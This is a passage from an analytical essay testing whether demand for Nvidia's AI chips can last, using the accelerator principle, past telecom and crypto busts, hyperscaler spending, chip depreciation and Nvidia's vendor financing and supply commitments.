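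Neumann's comparison also fits some layers better than others. Many firms could build container ships and buy containers, so shipping lines had few ways of keeping rivals out. Server makers and AI clouds are in a similar position, but TSMC's factories and Nvidia's software are much harder to copy. Nordhaus's 2.2 percent is an average across the economy, so a few companies could have kept far more. Users don't necessarily keep the gain as profit either. If every retailer cuts its costs with the same AI system, competition forces them to pass the saving on to shoppers, as happened with freight.

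Intel earned a gross margin of about 50 percent or more every year from 1996 to 2021, even as personal computers became much cheaper and more useful and most of that gain went to the people who used them. In 2022 the margin fell to 43 percent, as PC sales slumped and customers turned to AMD, which by then had TSMC making its best processors.

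## Testing whether demand for the equipment will last

This check is about how much new equipment customers will order next year, which could fall even if they find AI useful. Micron's customers were still using memory when they cut their orders. Nvidia is much harder to replace than Micron, but that wouldn't protect its sales if its customers already owned enough accelerators.

The test starts with end revenue, which is what the final users of AI pay, not what companies in the supply chain pay each other. Suppose a law firm pays an AI developer $100, the developer pays $60 of that to an AI cloud for computing, and the cloud pays $30 of the $60 to Nvidia for chips. The three companies' sales total $190, but end revenue is $100. Demand for the cloud and the chips is derived demand, so it lasts only as long as users like the law firm keep paying or somebody expects them to.

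### Why orders can fall while end revenue grows

In *Business Acceleration and the Law of Demand* (1917), the American economist John Maurice Clark argued that demand for machinery depends on both the size and the growth rate of demand for the finished product. Economists call this the accelerator principle, which is unrelated to accelerator chips. Albert Aftalion and others had published versions of it earlier, according to HET Website's *The Aftalion-Clark Accelerator*.

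Suppose every $1 of yearly end revenue requires $2 of equipment, and a fifth of the equipment wears out or goes out of date each year. Customers then order enough each year to replace that fifth and to support any growth in end revenue.

| Year | End revenue | Equipment needed | Added for growth | Replaced | Orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $100 | $200 | | | |
| 2 | $200 | $400 | $200 | $40 | $240 |
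| 3 | $300 | $600 | $200 | $80 | $280 |
| 4 | $360 | $720 | $120 | $120 | $240 |
| 5 | $360 | $720 | $0 | $144 | $144 |

In year 4 end revenue rises by 20 percent, but orders fall by 14 percent. End revenue grows by only $60, compared with $100 the year before, so customers add less equipment. In year 5 end revenue stays at its record level and customers only replace existing equipment, so orders fall another 40 percent, to about half their peak.

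The faster end revenue has grown, the faster it must keep growing to hold orders level. If it doubles one year, it must grow by 40 percent the next, and if it grows by 50 percent, it must then grow by 27 percent. These thresholds depend on the replacement rate but not on the $2, because that figure multiplies every part of the sum.

Real buyers are less mechanical than this. They order equipment before the revenue they expect arrives, and the amount they need per dollar of revenue changes as machines improve or become more expensive. The economist Murray Rothbard, in the Mises Institute's *Man, Economy, and State with Power and Market*, called the principle a fallacy as an explanation of economy-wide booms and slumps. It fits a single tool seller better, since its customers do need more machines when they have more work, and fewer new ones when the work stops growing.

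A shortage also delays the effect. While a seller has more orders than it can fill, a drop in new orders shortens the queue before it reduces sales. Nvidia expects to be in that position until at least January 2028, so its sales could keep rising for some time after its customers' needs begin to slow.

### Telecoms after 2000

American telephone and internet companies cut their spending on equipment and buildings from nearly $120 billion in 2000 to less than $60 billion in 2003. Yet the industry's revenue stayed close to $300 billion a year between 2000 and 2002, and internet traffic kept growing fast.

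The companies that made optical equipment lost far more of their sales than the network operators did.

| Company | Main telecoms product | Sales at the peak | Sales two years later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corning | Optical fibre | $7.1 billion (2000) | $3.2 billion |
| JDS Uniphase | Components for optical networks | $3.2 billion (year to June 2001) | $0.7 billion |
| Ciena | Equipment that sends signals down fibre | $1.6 billion (year to October 2001) | $0.3 billion |

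Corning also made glass for other uses, so its fibre business shrank by more than the company as a whole. Lucent, Nortel and Cisco, which were much larger, had also lent money to some of the operators that stopped buying.

The operators had planned for the wrong growth rate. People in the industry often said that internet traffic was doubling every 100 days, or growing more than twelvefold a year. Kerry Coffman and Andrew Odlyzko of AT&T Labs estimated that it was roughly doubling every year. An operator that built for the higher rate had several years of spare capacity after one year of construction. New equipment also let a single fibre carry dozens of signals in different colours of light, so the operators could meet much of the later growth with cable already in the ground.

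Replacement orders couldn't fill the gap, because fibre lasts for decades. Accelerators go out of date in years, so a glut of them would probably clear sooner than the fibre glut did. End revenue is also growing much faster in AI than it was in telecoms. But the telecom operators' suppliers lost half or more of their sales without a fall in the operators' revenue.

### Cryptocurrency in 2018

Nvidia went through a smaller bust of this kind after the cryptocurrency boom of 2017. The miners who bought its graphics cards mostly used them to mine ether, a digital coin whose price fell from about $1,400 in January 2018 to less than $100 that December. Most miners were then spending more on electricity than their coins were worth, so they stopped buying cards.

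Nvidia sold $289 million of chips made specifically for miners in the quarter to April 2018. It expected to sell $100 million the next quarter but sold only $18 million. The damage looked small at first because Nvidia's total revenue was more than $3 billion. But many miners had bought ordinary gaming cards, which Nvidia counted as gaming sales. Shops and distributors had stocked up for a boom that was over, and miners were selling their used cards to gamers who might otherwise have bought new ones.

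In November 2018 Nvidia forecast revenue of $2.7 billion for the quarter to January 2019, and its shares fell by almost a fifth in a day. Actual revenue was $2.2 billion. Gaming sales were $954 million, 45 percent lower than a year earlier. Weaker demand from cryptocurrency miners was probably the main cause, though Nvidia also blamed a weak Chinese economy and slow sales of its newest cards.

Investors had little chance of judging the size of the risk from Nvidia's reports. In May 2022 the US Securities and Exchange Commission found that Nvidia had failed to disclose in two quarters of 2017 that cryptocurrency mining was a significant part of the growth in its gaming sales. Nvidia paid $5.5 million without admitting or denying the findings. The case shows that a seller's sales categories can hide who is buying its products and what they use them for.

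### What AI's biggest buyers spend and what AI developers earn

*Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta together spent more than $210 billion on capital projects in the third quarter of 2026, 84 percent more than a year earlier. The companies expect to spend $720 to $740 billion for the full year, and Fitzgerald thinks they are likely to spend a combined trillion dollars in 2027.

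The two largest independent AI developers had about $27 billion in revenue in the same quarter. Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion, up from $1.4 billion a year before (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). OpenAI's was $10 billion, almost three times as much as a year before (The Straits Times, 2026, *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion*). The hyperscalers therefore spent nearly $8 on capital projects for every $1 of these two developers' revenue.

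The gap is smaller than that ratio suggests. Amazon's $79 billion includes warehouses as well as data centres, and some of the new data centres do ordinary computing. Google and Microsoft sell their own AI products, and Meta uses AI to choose which advertisements people see, which raises its income but doesn't appear as AI revenue. Software companies also buy access to Anthropic's or OpenAI's models and resell it at a higher price, so end users pay more than the developers receive.

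Neither developer covers its costs yet. Landymore (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses* that OpenAI had an operating loss of $10.9 billion, more than its revenue. Landymore also described a dispute over OpenAI's annualised revenue, a projection of a full year's income. In October OpenAI gave a figure of about $50 billion, $20 billion less than it had told investors a month earlier. Revenue for a finished quarter is a safer figure for this check.

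Anthropic came much closer to breaking even, with an operating loss of $567 million after a profit of $974 million the quarter before. Nolan reported that the company mainly blamed computing capacity bought under short-term contracts, which costs significantly more than capacity under its long-term deals. Anthropic has committed to about $895 billion of future spending, mostly on computing and infrastructure. That equals 13 years of revenue at the third quarter's rate. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026) added that the total excludes another $150 to $175 billion of estimated computing payments. These commitments support demand for accelerators for years, but only if Anthropic's revenue grows enough to pay for them.

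The accelerator principle gives a rough idea of how much growth that requires. The two developers together earned more than five times as much as a year earlier. If a fifth of the equipment needs replacing each year, end revenue has to grow by another 64 percent next year just to keep equipment orders level after a fivefold rise. For orders to grow by the 75 percent that Nvidia forecasts for its next fiscal year, end revenue would have to rise by about 127 percent, taking the two developers from an annual rate of $108 billion to about $245 billion. They could well manage that, but if orders grew as forecast and revenue grew much more slowly, the stock of equipment would be growing faster than revenue.

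Anthropic's revenue growth has already slowed in dollars as well as in percentage terms. Its revenue rose by 144 percent, or about $6.8 billion, in the second quarter and by 47 percent, or about $5.4 billion, in the third. OpenAI added around $3 billion in the third quarter and may have made up the difference. Anthropic might also have sold more with more computing capacity, in which case the slowdown came from a shortage of equipment and doesn't suggest that demand for it is weakening.

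The hyperscalers report the same kind of shortage. *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* (Chittum, 2026) reports that Google's cloud revenue more than doubled in a year, that Microsoft's cloud business Azure grew 48 percent, and that Microsoft's finance chief Amy Hood said demand still exceeded supply. Microsoft cut its 2026 spending forecast by $5 billion only because outside suppliers were late in delivering capacity.

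The companies can no longer pay for equipment as easily. By Fitzgerald's count, their combined free cash flow, the cash left after running costs and capital spending, was $62 billion over the twelve months to September 2026, down from $209 billion a year earlier, and it was negative for Amazon, Google and Meta in the latest quarter. The four companies are very profitable and can borrow, but they can't keep raising capital spending by 84 percent a year unless AI brings in much more cash.

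In *Can enterprise AI pay for the boom?* (2026), the technology analyst Dave Vellante argued that a bust becomes likely if the supply of computing catches up before businesses have found uses that pay for it. This fits the accelerator principle. Vellante expects the danger to be greatest in 2029, but that forecast depends on how long the shortages of chips and memory last.

### David Cahn's test

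In September 2023 David Cahn, a partner at the venture capital firm Sequoia, proposed a quick way to calculate how much revenue from final users the AI build-out needs. He took Nvidia's annual rate of sales, then about $50 billion, and doubled it because chips make up about half the cost of running a data centre. The rest goes on energy, buildings and backup generators. He then doubled it again, to $200 billion, so that companies selling AI to final users could earn a gross margin of 50 percent. When he repeated the calculation nine months later, in Sequoia's *AI's $600B Question*, the result had tripled to $600 billion.

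Nvidia reported data-centre sales of $107.6 billion for the quarter to October 2026, up 110 percent from a year earlier. At that rate it sells $430 billion a year, and multiplying that by four gives about $1.7 trillion. Cahn's latest figure is higher. Tim Fernholz reported in a July 2026 issue of the newsletter StrictlyVC that Cahn now counted $1.5 trillion of AI infrastructure spending in 2026 and $3 trillion of revenue needed to justify it.

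A figure like $1.7 trillion is the revenue that one year's purchases have to bring in over their whole working life. If the chips last five years, that is about $340 billion a year. People often unfairly compare the full $1.7 trillion with a single year of AI revenue.

Revenue must also cover the cost of chips bought in earlier years. Nvidia sold roughly $650 billion of data-centre products in the five years to October 2026, which comes to about $130 billion a year if the cost is spread over a five-year life. Doubling that to cover the rest of the data centre, and doubling it again to allow for the margin, gives required revenue of $520 billion a year. This figure changes considerably with the assumed life.

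| Assumed life of the chips | Yearly end revenue needed in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| 3 years | about $800 billion |
| 5 years | about $520 billion |
| 6 years | about $440 billion |

These figures are fairer to compare with this year's revenue, but the gap is still wide. OpenAI and Anthropic together earn at a rate of $108 billion a year, about a fifth of the five-year figure. Other companies' AI revenue closes part of the gap, but the calculation also leaves out the cost of custom chips, which revenue has to cover too.

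The $1.7 trillion is the better guide to whether today's orders can last. If customers kept buying $430 billion of chips every year, after five years they would own five years' worth, and the yearly requirement would be exactly $1.7 trillion. The requirement is therefore rising towards Cahn's number. If Nvidia's data-centre sales grow by 75 percent over the next year, the five-year version will be nearly $1 trillion by October 2027.

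Neither version can be used to predict when orders will fall. In June 2024 Cahn thought the chip shortage was largely over and warned that demand would drop once customers had stockpiled enough chips, though he expected one more surge when Nvidia's next generation arrived. Nvidia's quarterly data-centre sales have since quadrupled. The revenue gap he identified was real, but customers with plenty of cash were willing to spend before the revenue arrived, and it then grew faster than almost anyone had expected.

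### How long the chips last

The assumed life of a chip also affects how profitable its owner looks. Rajgopal (2026), in *How Old Are Meta's AI Chips?*, gave the example of a $40,000 chip. Doubling its assumed life from four years to eight cuts the yearly depreciation charge from $10,000 to $5,000, which raises reported profit even though the business itself has not changed.

Michael Burry, the investor whose bet against American mortgages features in *The Big Short*, says the big technology companies overestimate how long their equipment will last. He estimates they will understate depreciation by about $176 billion between 2026 and 2028, or nearly $60 billion a year. Google told investors in October 2026 that its servers and networking equipment generally last six years. Meta lengthened its estimate to five and a half years at the start of 2025, while Amazon shortened its estimate for some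 servers from six years to five, citing the speed of progress in AI.

The physical evidence is mostly against Burry. Zeoli (2026) noted in *How Long Does a GPU Last?* that Google Cloud shut down its last P100 chips nine years after their launch and Microsoft retired its V100s after eight years, although the chips still worked in both cases. One American research cluster ran 448 A100 chips for about two and a half years and 608 H100s for about five months, and needed six replacement cards in all, a failure rate of less than 1 percent a year for each model.

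A chip that works isn't necessarily worth the electricity, however. If a new chip does several times as much work per watt and the data centre can't get more power, the owner may replace an old chip that still works. Zeoli argued that a chip earns most of its money in its early years, while the usual accounting spreads the cost evenly, so current profits look too high even if six years is the right lifespan. Rajgopal made the related point that the survival of old chips doesn't prove that the accounting is right or that the spending has paid off.

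Cooper (2026), in *Hyperscaler depreciation*, found the assumed lives reasonable but criticised how companies account for revising them. American accounting rules apply the change only to future years. Suppose a $60,000 server has an assumed life of six years, so its owner records a depreciation charge of $10,000 a year. After three years, $30,000 is left to charge. If the owner then decides the server will last only one more year, that year's charge is $30,000, three times as much as before. A similar change across many data centres would cut reported profits suddenly, and could make boards and shareholders less willing to approve new orders.

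Long-lived chips make the buyers' spending easier to justify, but they reduce the seller's replacement orders. If Nvidia's $650 billion of recent data-centre equipment lasts five years, replacing it will bring in about $130 billion a year at today's prices, less than a third of the current $430 billion a year. If it lasts eight years, the figure is about $80 billion. More than three-quarters of that equipment is less than two years old, so little of it needs replacing yet. Nearly all of Nvidia's present sales therefore depend on customers wanting more computing power than they have.

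### What renters pay

The hourly price AI clouds charge for accelerators is the quickest public sign of whether demand is holding up, because it moves with demand. Hyperscalers' spending is a slower sign because they sign orders long in advance and report it only quarterly.

Suppose an AI cloud provider spends $50,000 on an accelerator, including its share of the server and the building. It rents the chip out for $3 an hour and finds a customer 80 percent of the time, which brings in about $21,000 a year. After $6,000 for electricity and staff, it has $15,000 left, so it recovers its money in a little over three years. If the rent halves to $1.50, only about $4,500 is left and recovery takes 11 years, which is longer than the chip is likely to stay useful. The provider would keep renting out the chips it already had, because they would still earn more than they cost to run, but it wouldn't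 buy another one, so the seller could lose its orders even while existing chips stayed in use.

Rents for Nvidia's H100, a Hopper chip, reached $8 an hour during the 2023 shortage and were often below $3 by late 2024. Cahn saw the drop as a sign that computing power was becoming a commodity. But Nvidia's sales kept rising, so the drop from an extreme price did not hurt them while rents still covered the cost of new chips.

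In 2026 the evidence has been mixed. The July issue of StrictlyVC summarised a TechCrunch article arguing that supply was broadening and chip prices were falling. In November, Colette Kress reported higher renewal prices for Hopper chips, which suggests the opposite. That month Duprey (2026), in *Michael Burry Warned AI Chips Would Lose Value Fast*, also found that rental prices for older chips weakened Burry's case. The more recent reports point to scarcity, which fits the hyperscalers' statements about unmet demand.

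Renewals can be misleading evidence of lasting demand, though. *The Second Contract* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) pointed out that an owner will accept almost any rent that is better than leaving a powered rack switched off, and that a customer won't pay more than it would cost to produce the computing itself. The price within those limits depends partly on the companies' other dealings with each other. Microsoft provided 67 percent of CoreWeave's revenue in 2025 and also competes with it, so a renewal between the two would be weaker evidence about the market than a rent paid by an unrelated customer.

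### The DeepSeek scare

On 27 January 2025, Nvidia's shares fell 17 percent, wiping out almost $600 billion of market value, at the time the largest one-day loss in American stock market history. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI developer, had released a model that rivalled the best American ones on many tests. DeepSeek had reported that the final training run of the underlying model cost about $5.6 million. That figure excluded earlier experiments, salaries and the purchase of the chips, but it still suggested that developers could need far less equipment.

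In terms of the accelerator principle, investors feared that each $1 of end revenue would soon require $1 of equipment or less, down from $2. If that had happened and end revenue had stayed the same, customers would suddenly have owned at least twice as much equipment as they needed, and orders would have almost stopped for years.

End revenue rose. Nvidia's data-centre sales were $35.6 billion in the quarter that ended the day before its shares fell, and three times that in the quarter to October 2026. The shares had recovered their losses by the summer of 2025. Developers used the cheaper methods to build larger models and to run them for longer on each task, and lower prices attracted more users. Economists call this a rebound effect, or the Jevons paradox, after William Stanley Jevons, who argued in 1865 that more efficient steam engines would increase Britain's use of coal.

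Greater efficiency doesn't always raise demand for equipment. In telecoms, better optical equipment let each fibre carry far more traffic, and traffic didn't grow fast enough to fill the fibre. The outcome depends on how strongly use responds to price. If the price of AI falls by 60 percent, about as much as Kress reported, customers must use two and a half times as much for their total spending to stay level. Equipment orders also depend on whether use grows faster than the chips and software improve.

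So far, use has risen enough in response to lower prices to make up for them. Anthropic estimates that price cuts and discounts reduced its revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters of 2026, but its total revenue still rose by $5.4 billion. Without the cuts, the growth in use would have raised revenue by about $6 billion, ten times the amount lost to lower prices.

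## Checking what the seller has lent to customers and promised to suppliers

Orders are weaker evidence of demand if the seller helped fund them. A storekeeper who sells shovels on credit shares the diggers' risk. So does one who promises to buy from the blacksmith for years, because the store then needs diggers to keep buying.

In both cases sales look healthy for a while, so investors have to check other parts of the accounts.

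| What the seller does | Where to find it | Where a loss appears |
|---|---|---|
| Gives customers longer to pay, or lends to them | Receivables, the money customers owe | Charges for bad debts |
| Buys shares in customers | Investments on the balance sheet, and purchases in the cash flow statement | Other income, below operating profit |
| Guarantees a customer's debt or rent | Notes on guarantees | A charge once the seller expects to pay |
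| Promises to buy parts | Notes on commitments, then inventories when the parts arrive | Cost of sales, which lowers gross margin |

Companies usually leave guarantees and promised purchases off the balance sheet, the list of what they own and owe, until a payment becomes likely or the goods arrive. At Nvidia, these commitments are now larger than everything on the balance sheet.

### How a seller can pay for its own sales

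Suppose a chip seller invests $100 in an AI developer in return for shares, and an outside investor puts in another $100. The developer spends all $200 on the seller's chips, which cost $50 to make. The seller reports a gross profit of $150 on revenue of $200, half of which came from its own investment. The investment doesn't reduce that profit, because the seller has swapped cash for shares.

The seller has paid out $150 in cash and received $200, so it is $50 ahead. If the developer thrives, the shares gain value and the seller does better than it would have on an ordinary sale. If the developer fails, the shares are worthless and the seller has made $50 instead of the $150 it would have made on an ordinary sale. A seller with a gross margin of 20 percent would have spent $160 making the chips and would be $60 down.

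A high margin therefore makes vendor financing much safer, but only if the chips would otherwise have gone unsold. During a shortage, another customer would have paid $200 in cash, so the seller loses the full $100 if the developer fails.

The following year's sales are also at risk. If the outside investor puts in another $100 and the seller puts in nothing, the developer can buy only $100 of chips. The seller's revenue halves, even though outside investment in the developer hasn't fallen.

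A loan works much the same way, except that the developer must repay it. With a guarantee, a bank lends the $100 and the seller pays only if the developer can't. Because the seller pays nothing at first, a guarantee is the easiest kind of vendor financing to overlook.

Lending to customers is often good business. Car makers have done it for a century, since they can repossess the car if a buyer stops paying, and buyers rarely all lose their jobs at once. Lending is riskier when customers are all pursuing the same opportunity, because they tend to fail together. New orders would be falling at the same time, and the seller would have to resell repossessed equipment in a glut.

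### General Electric's utility shares

General Electric, formed in 1892 by the merger of Edison General Electric and Thomson-Houston, ran into this problem within about a year. The two companies had sold generators and motors to local firms that wanted to light towns or run electric trams. Many of these firms had little cash, so the manufacturers had accepted their shares and bonds as partial payment.

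In the financial panic of 1893, General Electric needed cash to pay its short-term debts, but few people wanted to buy securities in small electric companies. It sold a large block of these securities to a group of its own shareholders for about $4 million, roughly a third of their face value. It paid no dividends on its ordinary shares again until 1899, and in 1898 it cut its share capital by 40 percent to account for its losses.

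Electricity turned out to be as useful as General Electric had hoped, but utilities needed years to earn back the cost of their equipment, and the company's lenders wanted their money within months. In 1905 General Electric set up a separate company, Electric Bond and Share, to finance and advise utilities. This time General Electric could wait to be repaid, and the business prospered for two decades.

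### Lucent and Nortel

Lucent, the equipment maker that AT&T spun off in 1996, had promised its customers about $8.1 billion in loans and guarantees by the autumn of 2000. That was more than a quarter of its annual sales and several times its annual profit. Its Canadian rival Nortel had promised about $3.1 billion. Many of the borrowers were new telephone and internet companies that had never made a profit.

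One of Lucent's customers was Winstar, which used rooftop radio links to sell telephone and internet service to offices. In 1998 Lucent agreed to lend it up to $2 billion, largely to buy equipment and services from Lucent. A bankruptcy court later found that Lucent had pressed Winstar to buy equipment it didn't need near the end of financial quarters, so that Lucent could report more revenue. Winstar went bankrupt in April 2001, still owing Lucent hundreds of millions of dollars. The court ordered Lucent to return $188 million that Winstar had repaid a few months before the bankruptcy, and an appeals court upheld the order in 2009.

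Lucent took charges of about $2.2 billion for bad debts and customer loans in its financial year to September 2001, and about $1.3 billion the next year. Nortel took more than $1 billion in similar charges in 2001.

These losses were smaller than the sales that disappeared when telecom operators cut their spending. Lucent's annual sales fell from about $29 billion in 2000 to $12 billion in 2002, and Nortel's from $30 billion to less than $11 billion. Most of that drop would have happened without vendor financing, since Corning and other suppliers also lost half their sales or more. But the financing had made the boom look bigger than it was, and it left the two companies with bad loans when they most needed cash.

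### What Nvidia has put into its customers

Headlines don't reliably show how much Nvidia has invested. In September 2025 it announced a plan to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI, which would deploy at least 10 gigawatts of Nvidia systems. Fortune (2025) reported that December that the plan was still a letter of intent, according to Colette Kress, Nvidia's chief financial officer. In February 2026 OpenAI announced a funding round that included $30 billion from Nvidia.

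Nvidia also agreed in November 2025 to invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic, which said in February that its latest funding round included part of that money. Nvidia bought $2 billion of CoreWeave shares in January 2026.

Nvidia (2026) reported in its cash flow statement that it spent $42.4 billion on shares in other companies in the six months to 26 July 2026, compared with $1.2 billion in the same months of 2025. This spending rose from 1.4 percent of revenue to 24 percent. Some of the money went to companies that aren't customers, such as suppliers, so this doesn't mean that Nvidia paid for 24 percent of its own sales. But an investor could safely have ignored these purchases in 2025, and that is no longer true.

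The venture investor Tunguz (2026) put Nvidia's shareholdings in AI start-ups and AI clouds at $101 billion in August. That is nearly a third of the company's total assets of $320 billion.

Gains on these shares have raised Nvidia's reported profits. In the six months to July its other income, mostly from investments, was about $24 billion, or 17 percent of its profit before tax. More than half of that came from price rises in listed shares it still held. In the October quarter other income was only $1.5 billion, according to Nvidia's *Form 10-Q* (2026). Operating income, which excludes these gains, is the better measure of the chip business's performance. It was $77.5 billion that quarter, more than double the figure a year earlier.

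### Guarantees and easier terms

Nvidia also supports AI clouds without buying their shares. In September 2025 it guaranteed $6.3 billion of spending on CoreWeave's computing capacity through 2032, or about $900 million a year, according to the news summary *Field Of GPUs*. Nvidia has to pay for any of that capacity CoreWeave can't rent out to others.

By mid-2026 the research firm SemiAnalysis (2026) saw financing as one of the biggest obstacles to building more computing capacity. It described a wider programme in which Nvidia guarantees AI clouds a minimum revenue from their chips and takes a share of anything they earn above it. With a minimum of $25 million a year and a one-fifth share, for example, Nvidia would collect $2 million if the chips brought in $35 million and pay $10 million if they brought in $15 million.

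The guarantee helps the cloud borrow, since its lenders can count on the $25 million. But Nvidia would have to pay when rents are low, which happens when accelerators are plentiful and Nvidia would be selling fewer of them.

Nvidia also rents computing power from cloud companies, some of which buy its chips. *Primary documents*, a wiki that quotes company filings, put these agreements at $26 billion in October 2025, with payments continuing into the 2030s. By July 2026 they were worth $29 billion. Kress has said that Nvidia uses the capacity for its own research, so these are real purchases, but they also give customers income that depends on Nvidia.

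Customers are also taking longer to pay. Tunguz calculated that Nvidia's average wait for payment had risen from 45 days to 60. At July's rate of sales, a little over $1 billion a day, the extra 15 days amount to about $16 billion of credit. Tunguz attributed the rise to Nvidia giving buyers easier terms. Shipping more products late in the quarter could also have caused it, so the next few quarters will be better evidence of whether terms have eased.

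### The Ohio campus

Nvidia's largest guarantee is for a data-centre campus in Ohio that OpenAI will rent for 20 years. Early reports put Nvidia's support at about $250 billion. Hong (2026), in *OpenAI data center deal with Nvidia comes in $145 billion lower*, reported that the signed version caps it at $105 billion and that the deal had raised concerns about artificial demand for chips. The signed version covers a first phase of 4.25 gigawatts. Nvidia is also investing $1.5 billion in the developer, SB Energy, according to Lilly (2026), in *NVIDIA Backs OpenAI’s Gigantic 8GW Ohio AI Mega-Campus In Restructured Deal*.

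Commentators disagreed about what Nvidia had guaranteed. *Nvidia's $105bn Ohio guarantee covers buildings, not OpenAI* (Dina, 2026) described it as a promise about the value of the data centres. On that reading, Nvidia pays if OpenAI leaves and the buildings are worth less than the guaranteed amount. State of AI's *Nvidia Just Guaranteed $105 Billion of OpenAI's Rent* (2026) instead treated it as support for OpenAI's rent.

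Both risks depend on OpenAI, so the difference matters less than it seems. Peddie's *Nvidia financial results for Q2’26–FY’27* quotes Kress as saying that Nvidia's exposure declines as OpenAI pays its rent. The guarantee takes effect in phases as the data centres become ready, and Nvidia expects the first phase in its fiscal 2029, which begins in early 2028. Nvidia would therefore lose most if OpenAI failed soon after the buildings were finished.

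In a post on the day of the announcement, Jensen Huang denied that the deal was circular financing, writing, "No. OpenAI will pay the lease." State of AI pointed out that OpenAI has also agreed to repay Nvidia anything it pays under the guarantee. But Nvidia would have to pay only if something had gone wrong, and OpenAI might then have little money to repay it. OpenAI's operating loss in the third quarter was bigger than its revenue, so for now its rent payments depend partly on investors.

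Nvidia still has good reasons to take the risk. The campus will use almost only Nvidia's equipment, and Kress estimated that each generation of equipment there could bring in $150 to $200 billion. That fits her earlier figure of $40 billion per gigawatt, or $170 billion for 4.25 gigawatts. At a gross margin of 72 percent, $170 billion in sales would give Nvidia a gross profit of about $122 billion, more than its maximum loss on the guarantee. This works only if OpenAI or its backers pay for the chips with money that didn't come from Nvidia.

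### How Nvidia's exposure compares with Lucent's

Nvidia had $3.5 billion of smaller guarantees in July, and the Ohio deal brings the total to $108.5 billion, about a quarter of the $424 billion of sales that Nvidia expects this fiscal year. Lucent's promises were a similar share of its sales. But Nvidia could cover its guarantees with five months of its current net income, while Lucent would have needed several years of profits. Nvidia's support also includes about $100 billion of shares, which could lose much of their value in the same slump.

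Most of Nvidia's sales still go to hyperscalers, which have large profits and can borrow easily. Secwatch.observer reported that sales to AI clouds, industrial firms and other businesses rose 195 percent in the year to October, raising their share of data-centre sales from about 31 percent to 44 percent. Some of these buyers are also rich, but the group includes the AI clouds that Nvidia supports.

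Outside lenders could take over some of the risk. In August 2026 Huang announced a partnership with six large financial firms, including BlackRock and Goldman Sachs, that aims to provide $500 billion for AI infrastructure. If those firms lend their clients' money without a guarantee from Nvidia, they will have a strong reason to check whether Nvidia's customers can repay it. If Nvidia guarantees the loans, the firms will mostly be assessing Nvidia's ability to repay instead.

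Official bodies have worried more about the lending than about Nvidia. In December 2025 the Bank of England warned that closer links between AI companies and credit markets, and among AI companies, could make a fall in share prices more damaging. In January 2026 researchers at the Bank for International Settlements, which is owned by central banks, described AI investment moving from companies' own cash to debt. They found that lenders charged AI companies about the same interest as other firms, although shareholders valued them as if they would grow exceptionally fast. They argued that either the lenders were underestimating the risk or the shareholders were expecting too much.

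### Cisco's unsold parts

A seller that takes only cash from its customers can still lose heavily by ordering too much from its suppliers. In 2000 Cisco, which made much of the equipment that directs internet traffic, couldn't get enough components, and its customers faced long waits. It promised to buy more parts and built up its inventory to shorten the waits.

Some of the orders in that queue were duplicates. Suppose ten network operators each need ten routers. Because of the delays, each orders ten from Cisco and ten from a rival, planning to cancel whichever order would arrive later. Each manufacturer buys parts for 100 routers, although the operators need only 100 in total. When deliveries speed up and the operators cancel their duplicates, each manufacturer is left with parts for about 50 routers that nobody wants.

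Cisco's real customers were also cutting their budgets, so it had both problems at once. Its sales fell from $6.7 billion in the quarter to January 2001 to $4.7 billion in the next. It then took a charge of about $2.2 billion for excess inventory, equal to nearly half of that quarter's sales.

Cisco's accounts showed that its inventories roughly doubled in the six months to January 2001, while its quarterly sales rose by less than a fifth. Inventories that grow much faster than sales suggest that a company has been buying for orders that may never turn into deliveries.

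Nvidia looked healthy by that test in July 2026. Its inventories had risen by 48 percent in six months, from $21.4 billion to $31.6 billion, and its quarterly sales by 41 percent. But most of what Nvidia has agreed to buy hasn't arrived, so its inventories don't include it.

### Nvidia's $390 billion of orders

Nvidia's supply commitments rose from $279 billion to $390 billion in the quarter to October 2026. Dividing them by cost of sales, the direct cost of the goods the company delivers each quarter, gives a sense of their size.

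| Date | Supply commitments | Cost of sales that quarter | Quarters covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | $50.3 billion | $15.2 billion | 3.3 |
| April 2026 | $119 billion | $20.5 billion | 5.8 |
| July 2026 | $279 billion | $24.1 billion | 11.6 |
| October 2026 | $390 billion | $29.2 billion | 13.4 |

The commitments have grown almost eightfold in a year, while cost of sales has not quite doubled. They also run longer. In October 2025 Nvidia expected to pay nearly all of the $50.3 billion by January 2027. By August 2026 Kress was describing purchases of critical components for the next several years. The commitments cover manufacturing capacity as well as parts, and Kress said most of the rise from $119 billion to $279 billion was for memory.

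The estimate of 13 quarters is a kind of worst case because it leaves out any growth in Nvidia's sales. If sales grow by 75 percent next fiscal year, as Nvidia forecasts, they will reach about $740 billion. At a gross margin of 72.5 percent, the cost of those sales would be about $204 billion, and the $390 billion of commitments would cover a little less than two years. If sales stay at October's level, the commitments will last until early 2030. Nvidia now releases a new generation of accelerators about every year, and memory designed for one may not suit a later one.

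Nvidia has already had a small version of this problem. In April 2025 the US government began requiring a licence for exports to China of the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed for Chinese customers. Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge for H20 stock it couldn't sell and parts it had promised to buy, and its gross margin fell to about 61 percent that quarter. If Nvidia didn't need a fifth of its present commitments, it could lose as much as $78 billion, about 90 percent of October's gross profit. Nvidia is profitable enough to survive such a charge, but it would probably come when sales were also falling.

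Shilov (2026), in *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*, put Nvidia's total commitments to suppliers and customers at $540 billion. The $150 billion that isn't for supplies probably consists largely of the Ohio guarantee, along with cloud agreements and leases. Nvidia has signed data-centre leases of about 15 years that it expects to pass on to other companies. If no company takes them over, Nvidia will owe the rent itself.

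### Why Nvidia orders so far ahead

The best argument for these orders is that Nvidia can't sell chips without memory, and memory is scarce. Manufacturing Dive reported that Nvidia is working with the three main memory makers to increase their capacity. Nvidia also has agreements with Kinsus and Samsung Electro-Mechanics to support more production of substrates, the small boards that connect a chip to the rest of a machine. A supplier is more willing to expand a factory if a customer has already promised to buy the output.

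The orders may also keep rivals short of parts, which could protect Nvidia's margin during the shortage. If the shortage ends early, though, Nvidia will have to keep buying what it ordered while its rivals buy memory cheaply.

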